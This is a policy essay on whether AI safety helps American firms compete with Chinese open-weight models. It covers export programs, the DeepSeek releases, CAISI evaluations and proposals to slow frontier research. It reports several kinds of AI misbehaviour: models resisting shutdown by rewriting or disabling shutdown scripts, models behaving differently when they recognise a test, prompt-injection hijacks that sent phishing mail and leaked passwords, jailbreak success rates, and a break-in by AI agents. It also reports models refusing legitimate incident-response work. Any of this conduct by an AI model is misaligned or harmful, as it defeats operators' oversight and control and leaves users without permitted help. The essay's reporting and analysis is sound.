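The federal government already markets American AI as trusted, but it uses the word differently. Under an executive order from President Trump, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to assemble complete packages for American officials to present to foreign buyers. A package contains hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries, according to the department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury explains that the chosen groups may get government help with promotion, priority review of their export licenses, and referrals for federal financing.

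When the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) opened applications on April 1, it described American systems as "built on trusted hardware, secure data, and world-leading innovation". This kind of trust depends mostly on who made the parts and how well they are protected, so a package could be safe from Chinese espionage and still give patients bad advice. Nguyen's buyer instead trusts a system because an independent body has checked how it behaves.

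American Global Strategies also wants to sell trusted American AI, but under light regulation. It accepts that some rules will be needed to keep American AI in line with democratic values, as long as they don't hold back innovation. Someone could therefore support selling "trusted" American AI and oppose nearly everything Nguyen proposes.

The program attracted 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, and a Commerce official called it part of "a race America has to win", according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). By November the department had picked 33 groups, including one with the software company Salesforce, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. By then the program had become American SI Exports, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil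 (2026) had warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could end up approving deals the industry would have made anyway. If they are right, even strong sales under the program would be weak evidence that trust wins customers.

### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese developers have meanwhile found users abroad by giving their models away. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that the site had more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen by March 2026. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Chinese state media report, cites Hugging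 Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads, the largest share of any country.

Around the middle of 2026, the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese. Anthropic's highest-ranked model was seventh. Long Yue reported this ranking, and the same 41 percent download share for Chinese open-source models, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

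Both figures overstate China's share of overall AI use. The 41 percent is a share of downloads, so it leaves out closed models such as Claude, which can't be downloaded. OpenRouter's ranking leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. China leads in open-weight models, which are free to download, but OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more from AI than all of China's leading developers together.

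Price explains much of this. In Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, a researcher estimates that Chinese models offer about 90 percent of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost. Long says Anthropic charges $5 per million output tokens for a small model and $50 for its most powerful one. A company that generates a billion tokens a month would pay $5,000 or $50,000, depending on the model. UBS analysts found in June that about 60 percent of companies had put some limit on their AI spending. Many now use cheap models, including Chinese ones, for easy tasks and save the expensive models for complex reasoning and important code.

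Buyers also care about control. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* ranks whether a model is open or closed, alongside performance, among users' top considerations. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Williams warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

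### American companies that chose Chinese models

American companies should be among the buyers least likely to trust Chinese suppliers, so their use of Chinese AI suggests that trust does not decide sales. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of three American companies that use Chinese AI. The committees' Republican chairmen found that companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems. They also concluded that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

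Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only when an independent developer worked it out.

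Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. They kept the savings and dealt with the most obvious security problem themselves by running the models on American servers. The chairmen acknowledged that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei equipment in American phone networks. Phone companies, many of them small and rural, bought the Chinese company's affordable equipment despite official warnings, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The chairmen fear that AI will be harder to remove because a model can pass from product to product under new names. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, also sees Huawei's strategy in the way Chinese companies give away model weights and sell the services around them.

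But the committees' own evidence suggests that lock-in is weak for most uses. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. That should reassure the chairmen somewhat, but it weakens the trusted-export argument, because customers who can easily leave a Chinese supplier can leave an American one too. Lock-in is probably stronger for the data centers and chips that the export program also sells, which cost a great deal to replace.

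### The June 2026 suspension

In June the US government gave foreign customers a reason to doubt that American AI would stay available. Amazon security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak for two of Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Treasury secretary. Within about a day, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

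Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, including Americans. It said the letter had not explained the security concern in any detail. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days, on June 30, which was also the deadline for companies to apply to the government's program for exporting American AI.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) notes that the government relied on export law, although a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never takes the software out of the country. On June 23 one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The government's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military uses led some people to suspect retaliation.

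The shutdown probably did little to reduce the US lead in models, but it made American supply look unreliable. For example, a bank in Singapore that had built its fraud checks on Fable 5 would have lost them over a weekend because of a dispute it had no part in, while a competitor using a downloaded copy of Qwen would have been unaffected.

Rasser's conclusion still partly supports the trusted-export argument. He thinks the government acted so bluntly because it had no standard way to check Amazon's claim or to order a smaller remedy, such as fixing the flaw while the models stayed online. He proposes a federal agency to review the security of frontier models, with clear emergency powers and protection from industry and political pressure. Established testing might have shown within days whether the jailbreak was serious.

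However, Anthropic itself asked that June for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, and such a law would make these interruptions a permanent possibility. Foreign customers might accept a fair and predictable process more readily than a letter sent on a Friday, but some would still prefer a model that no government can switch off.

### GLM-5.2 and the models that refused

A month later, American safeguards hindered an American company's defense. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, it first tried using American AI, which meant submitting the attacker's real commands and code for analysis. The American models refused because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

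The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. They ran it on their own hardware and finished the job. *The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese* (2026), an opinion piece by Michael Aaron Cody, presents this as proof that the American industry can neither restrain its models nor protect its users. One refusal doesn't prove that, since nobody knows how many attackers the same safeguards have stopped, but in this case a safety measure clearly led a customer to use a Chinese product.

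American companies responded within days with an open letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. Dozens signed it, with Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among the first and OpenAI and Google joining later. Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, says that customers want to control their own data and avoid depending on one provider, but acknowledges that open weights carry real risks. Nvidia also led a new alliance to build open tools for cyber defense. Nvidia's argument has merit, but the company also had a commercial interest because it sells the chips that open models run on.

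Anthropic joined neither effort. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Amodei opposed a ban on open models but wanted the government to test all models above a certain level of ability, open or closed, before release. Perrigo adds that American models refuse such requests partly because the White House fears arming foreign hackers.

How much those refusals help depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. As free models get better, a refusal by Claude or GPT does less to stop criminals, while defenders lose just as much time to it. The refusals still help as long as the best closed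 models can do things the open ones can't.

### Control and sovereignty

Governments also want *AI sovereignty*, the ability to build, use and govern AI on their own terms. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes it as a once-niche concern that is now a widely shared priority. Boston Global Forum's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 article in which two CNAS researchers warned that many countries want to define sovereignty for themselves instead of accepting Washington's definition. Such a country may see a complete American package, from chips to applications, as a form of dependence even if it works well.

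Relying on Chinese models also carries risks. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that if Europe adopted them uncritically, it would only replace one dependency with another. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Beijing was moving toward a system in which companies could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

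In October China proposed new export controls on AI. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off supply, though it was not doing so, and that this alarmed start-ups and research institutions that had come to rely on Chinese models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* discussed the proposal as a possible shift in China's long support for open models, and what it could mean for AI sovereignty.

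Even so, if Beijing stops new releases, foreign users keep the models they have downloaded, though these slowly fall behind. When Washington acted in June, by contrast, users lost Fable 5 at once. A buyer who worries mainly about sudden interruption has good reason to prefer the Chinese model, or an American one with open weights.

But developers who release open weights give up some of the control that makes AI safe. They can't watch for dangerous uses of a model that runs on someone else's computers, as CNAS (2024) noted, and they can't recall it if a serious flaw turns up. The House chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models. Such models could win back customers, but testing before release would be their main safeguard.

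### Buyers who might pay for safety

Banks, hospitals and governments may still behave as Nguyen predicts. They face regulators, lawsuits and public inquiries, so a cheap model that fails can cost them much more than it saved. Most of the uses in the House report, such as customer support, involve smaller risks, which fits the prediction that Chinese AI will do best where price matters most.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies is less hopeful. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities will ignore security "as always" to get a lower initial price. The House chairmen seem to share the worry, since they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, which would be unnecessary if buyers in those fields already avoided them. The report also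 recommends a list of the AI models inside each product. Without one, even a cautious buyer may not know that a product contains a Chinese model.

Publishing safety test results can also count against American suppliers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during tests. By Nguyen's argument, such honesty should build trust, but it gave a major foreign regulator a reason to investigate that it did not have for developers that disclosed nothing.

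Nguyen's proposed reporting scheme would protect companies from American enforcement agencies, but Congress can't protect them from European ones. European investigations could still help in the long run if the agencies found that the companies had fixed their problems. European buyers might believe that finding more readily than anything the Commerce Department told them.

Developers can avoid some of the damage from safeguards. A model may not be able to tell a defender from an attacker, but its developer can verify security teams in advance and relax the restrictions for them. That would have helped Hugging Face only if it had signed up before the attack. Verification also would not satisfy a team that wants to keep evidence of a break-in on its own machines, which GLM-5.2 allowed.

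To address the supply problem, Rasser suggests that allied governments recognize each other's security reviews. A company could then test a model once for several markets, and a foreign regulator would have seen the evidence before Washington took action against the model. Chinese models could go through the same tests, as DeepSeek's have at CAISI, so buyers could compare them directly with American ones. American developers would gain customers only if their models did better and buyers thought the difference was worth the price.

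## What the DeepSeek releases of 2025 showed

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave away models that performed almost as well as the best American ones but had much weaker safeguards. If customers prefer safe AI, the weaker safeguards should have held the company back, so these releases are a rough test of the strong form of the competitiveness argument.

### The releases and the $6 million figure

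DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a general-purpose model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 on January 20, 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek trained V3's base model to do this by giving it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding tasks, and rewarding correct answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that this training raised an experimental version's score on a hard mathematics exam for American high school students from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

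The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the exam and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper. o1 scored higher on PhD-level science questions. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and use it commercially. The company updated V3 in March and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), assuming an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. It did not publish R1's cost until September 2025.

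| Training stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, including its experimental version | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

This total covers only the final training runs and leaves out salaries, earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for everything DeepSeek had spent to catch up with companies that spent billions. Bank of America called the V3 figure "misleading" because of these omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek's own report had said that the figure excluded earlier research.

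V3's main training used 2,048 chips for less than two months. Soon after R1's release, Amodei noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion. Renting 50,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, about 150 times the total in the table.

The figure is plausible for what it covers. A cost model in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's engineers were also unusually efficient. Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train a Llama model that was no stronger than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many hours, and both figures cover only the final training run.

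Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, argued that even this efficiency was roughly what the industry should have expected. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not billions. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3's lower ability should have halved the cost again, so a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an eighth would be just under $4 million. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

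### Why markets and Washington reacted

In the last week of January, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store. NBC DFW reported that its rise roiled American markets, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Investors feared that cheaper models would threaten the dominance of Nvidia and other AI leaders, according to CTV News. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if good models didn't need many. Amodei found the fall in its share price baffling, because companies had always put the savings from cheaper training into better models and had gone on to spend more. Later forecasts of training costs, such as Alexander's for GPT-6, supported his view.

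Washington worried instead about America's lead over China. Before the release, at least four American companies were at the frontier, and no Chinese company seemed to be. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". The release also raised doubts about export controls, since DeepSeek had trained R1 mainly on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first round of American limits. Washington did not ban their sale to China until October 2023.

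### What each view predicted

If safety is a competitive asset, DeepSeek should have lost users and customers because of its weak safeguards. Businesses would have tried R1, found it easy to misuse or manipulate, and gone back to American suppliers.

If safety is a handicap, American companies should have dropped their safeguards when a cheap rival appeared, and those that did should have gained on the rest.

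The weak form of the competitiveness argument is the more modest prediction that American companies could keep their safeguards without losing their lead.

### CAISI's evaluation

Testing the first prediction requires knowing how weak DeepSeek's safeguards were. On September 30, 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results.

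The largest differences were in security. CAISI tested AI agents against prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. Agents built on R1's May update, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

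CAISI also found that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test of ability, with the widest gap in software engineering and hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI said that its methods had limitations and that it was not claiming that any model was better overall, according to MeriTalk.

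### Objections to the comparison

Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through DeepSeek's online service. CAISI's tests therefore did not include the extra layer of protection in that service. The service's software checks each conversation for risky keywords, sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review, and withdraws answers that break the rules.

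In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without the extra safety layer gave unsafe answers to 25.2 percent of 1,120 questions, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o at 22 percent. With the layer, the rate fell to 8.5 percent, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 10.7 percent, but R1 refused 27.3 percent of the questions instead of 5.6 percent. On HarmBench, a public test, the layer raised R1's safety score from 35 to 89.3 percent, though part of the low score came from R1 reproducing song lyrics.

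CAISI's 94 percent figure therefore applies to R1 run on a company's own servers without added protection. It probably overstates the risk to people who used DeepSeek's app. But many businesses used the weights directly, and according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek left them to enforce safety themselves.

The cost comparison was weaker. CAISI reported that an American model cost 35 percent less than V3.1 for similar performance, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that this model was GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-5. The comparison is reasonable for a customer who only wants that level of performance, but it does not show that American models were generally cheaper. The advantage also did not last. In spring 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five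 of seven benchmarks.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the open-source developer Eric Hartford accused the agency of trying to control the narrative. He argued that a downloaded model sends no data to anyone, whereas customers of OpenAI's online service constantly send it data. He is right that a company can avoid sending its data to DeepSeek by running a downloaded model. But this does not answer the hijacking result, because an agent on a company's own server can still email the company's passwords to an attacker.

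The White House had told CAISI to evaluate the AI of "adversary" countries, and CAISI's parent department wanted to promote American models. These political aims are a reason to check CAISI's choice of comparisons. However, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had acknowledged similar weaknesses two weeks earlier. They wrote that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that R1's better reasoning made such plans more workable. They rated its built-in safety as "moderate".

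### Bans and continued adoption

Governments began banning the DeepSeek app from their devices months before CAISI published anything. Texas did so on January 31, 2025, Australia's federal government followed on February 4, and New York and Virginia did the same that month. Officials mainly feared that the app would send data to China, where the government could obtain it.

These bans show that a supplier can lose customers through distrust, but they provide little evidence about safeguards, because they would have applied equally to a Chinese app that refused every dangerous request. They also left private companies free to use DeepSeek, and a company that downloaded the weights avoided the problem that worried officials most.

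Private use grew quickly. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model on the site, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Other Chinese developers also gained users abroad in this period, as their lead in open-weight downloads shows.

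Download counts don't measure sales, and one company may download a model many times. But the growth continued after CAISI's warning. In the week after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on October 17, 2026, developers used it more than any other model on OpenRouter.

### The lessons people drew

Amodei concluded that the United States should tighten its chip controls. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they might be able to use it to build still better AI and extend their lead. He argued that R1 did not prove the controls had failed, because the government had never designed them to stop a company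 from getting tens of thousands of chips.

DeepSeek's chief executive had likewise told an interviewer that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company but money was not. Amodei was too optimistic about enforcement, though. He thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about two-thirds of that number by the end of 2025.

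Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They compared the AI race to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. Running might make sense for someone with a huge head start, but two runners at the same starting line should agree to cancel the race.

A simple formula shows the reasoning. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *W* the value of winning and *L* the cost of losing, and suppose that a truce leaves things as they are. Racing is better than a truce only if *pW* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

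*p* > *L* / (*W* + *L*).

If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 75 percent. A government that put its chance at 90 percent and then learned from R1 that it was closer to 60 should start looking for a truce.

Goldstein and Salib considered the objection that an AI lead may compound, so that each step forward is worth more than the last. They replied that this makes racing most attractive to a country already far ahead and least attractive near a tie. But if a small advantage decides who wins everything, an extra step matters most when the two sides are tied.

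The argument also depends on a truce that both sides would keep. Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint American-Chinese laboratory and mutual inspection, modeled partly on New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, though they acknowledged that the treaty's inspections had broken down. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he favored trying to cooperate but understood that China had shown little interest. The two countries were also not level in AI. Goldstein and Salib doubted that they were, and CAISI still found a clear gap in spring 2026.

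Others concluded that the American lead was too small to allow for safety rules. Three weeks after R1's release, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation. Amodei conceded part of this argument in the ChinaTalk interview, calling it "absolutely correct" that China could jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He proposed using chip controls to widen the lead and spending some of the extra time on safety.

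R1 is poor evidence for deregulation. American developers already faced few safety rules. No federal law required them to test models before release, while their Chinese rivals faced a mandatory assessment. DeepSeek saved money through better engineering, including a design that uses only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights for each token. American companies could copy that engineering without removing any safeguards.

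In testimony to a House committee, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich argued for more open academic research. DeepSeek's openness helped researchers elsewhere. One American researcher told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have taken some inspiration from R1. This counts against strict secrecy, since American developers can also learn from what their rivals publish.

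### DeepSeek's safety work by 2026

DeepSeek later took more responsibility for safety. It published its safety tests with the R1 paper in September 2025, after reviewers for the journal Nature asked for more detail. A year later, it paid the Beijing-based group Concordia AI to test a new version of V4 Pro but gave up any right to change the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reported in November that safety had improved substantially since the April version. It also found that the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models when DeepSeek's extra protections were switched on.

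The model remained vulnerable to determined attackers. Jailbreaks that testers adapted to it lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. It rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 percent of the relevant tests without the extra protections, and in 12 percent with them.

Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested V4.1 Flash without funding or help from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was coming, but in only 2 percent when testers told it to allow shutdown. Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognize that they were being tested, so the models may behave differently in ordinary use.

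Chinese AI models do not always have weak safeguards. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, the Chinese model used to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face. However, the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

### Which predictions held

The prediction that weak safeguards would drive users away from DeepSeek mostly failed. Its low price and openness were probably part of the reason. Another reason is that a jailbreak usually harms someone other than the customer. A company that uses R1 to summarize documents loses nothing if a stranger gets a different copy to explain how to make a bomb, so it has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses. Hijacking an AI agent, however, harms the customer directly. As more companies give agents access to their email and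 passwords, they may care more about preventing it than they did in 2025.

The prediction that American companies would drop their safeguards and gain from it was also wrong, at least about whether they would drop them. In July 2026 CAISI found that American models still refused sensitive biology questions much more often than the Chinese models it tested. Because the leading companies kept their safeguards, nobody knows whether they would have gained by dropping them.

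The evidence best supported the weak form of the argument, because American companies kept both their safeguards and a lead of several months. But they also had far more chips than their Chinese rivals, which could have hidden a considerable slowdown caused by the safeguards.

DeepSeek's models differed from American ones in price, openness and nationality as well as safety, so the company's success cannot show how much any one of these mattered. A better test would compare sales of two open-weight models with similar prices and abilities but different safeguards. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, come fairly close to meeting these conditions. CAISI found their general abilities similar, but GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack. If businesses that use AI agents came to prefer GLM-5.2 for that reason, it would be better evidence that safety attracts customers than anything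 that happened in 2025.

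## Slowing down while keeping the lead

American companies kept both their safeguards and their lead after DeepSeek's releases. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several AI companies proposed going much further and slowing the research itself. Some supporters said the United States could do this and still stay ahead of China. This is the most ambitious competitiveness argument for safety, because it has to show that the lead would survive a delay of months rather than days.

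### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

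His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
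3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators take little time from research, and Anthropic committed to them immediately. Coordination among democracies, by contrast, uses up the American lead, because China can continue at full speed.

On November 30, Part 2 of the essay outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use new models in AI research, and an agency could extend it. The government could stop a company from training or deploying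 a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities, which Parekh calls close to a license to train.

In September Amodei had also considered a limit on the compute that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities, because they reward a company for making its models safer. But the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, notes in *How to pace the US frontier* that under such thresholds a government could use subjective safety judgments to punish a company it disliked, while a compute limit would apply to every company equally. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes such punishment a realistic worry.

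### The limit Amodei sets

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, he warns, Chinese developers would take the lead without the same care. Even if those developers kept control of their AI, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

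Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. His rule therefore allows a slowdown of a year at most, but he hoped for an extra year or two. Gaining that much time would require a longer American lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answers worries about China partly by pointing to other ways of restraining it, and that he backs three export control bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. A government that adopted Amodei's slowdown without his export controls would take a much larger risk than he proposes.

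Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains which Chinese lead would be decisive, or how a better model would produce a larger fleet of drones without factories, minerals and trained units. He also finds it inconsistent to fear that AI will escape human control and then assume that Beijing will control Chinese AI. This criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei lists a Chinese loss of control as one of the dangers. The first objection is stronger. If military power depends heavily on manufacturing, a few months' lead in models protects the United States less than Amodei supposes, and the United States would lose less by giving some of it up.

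### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic would benefit from much of this plan. Limits on every frontier company tend to preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed them. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was beating OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters, and was about to go public. The export controls Anthropic wants would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

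Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think Amodei should decide how fast it develops. Part 2 gives that decision to a public agency, which partly answers the objection. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also supported the September plan, which suggests that it doesn't help only Anthropic, though all the leading companies might welcome a less expensive race.

Anthropic has slowed some of its own work. Its 14-day waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company has also started moving more than 100 additional technical employees from improving models to safety and security, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent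 in early trading on the day of the announcement.

### Forethought's calculation

Amodei treats the US lead in models as the limit on how much it can slow down. The research group Forethought argues that he is measuring the wrong lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at several years in compute but only a few months in research. A country that slowed its research but kept building data centers would therefore keep the larger advantage.

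Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. Labs do not share their chips, so he also compares a leading American lab with a Chinese one and finds that the American lab has about 3.5 times as much. More chips let a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, if the two labs' models are equally capable.

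These numbers imply a simple rule. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power *a*, then

3.5^*a* = 1.9, so *a* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

A power of 0.5 is a square root, and the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. Under this rule, a lab has to quadruple its compute to double its speed, and giving up three-quarters of its compute only halves its speed. The table applies the rule to an American lab that moves compute away from research.

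| Share of its research compute the American lab still uses | Compute compared with the Chinese lab | Speed compared with the Chinese lab | Speed compared with its own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 3.5 times | 1.87 times | 100 percent |
| 57 percent | 2 times | 1.41 times | 76 percent |
| 29 percent | Equal | Equal | 53 percent |
| 14 percent | Half | 0.71 times | 38 percent |

Parrack suggests something like the second row, in which the lab would spend twice as much compute on research as its Chinese counterpart, pull further ahead, and use the rest of its compute for safety and security. If the lab only wanted to keep its lead, it could slow to about half speed, as the third row shows.

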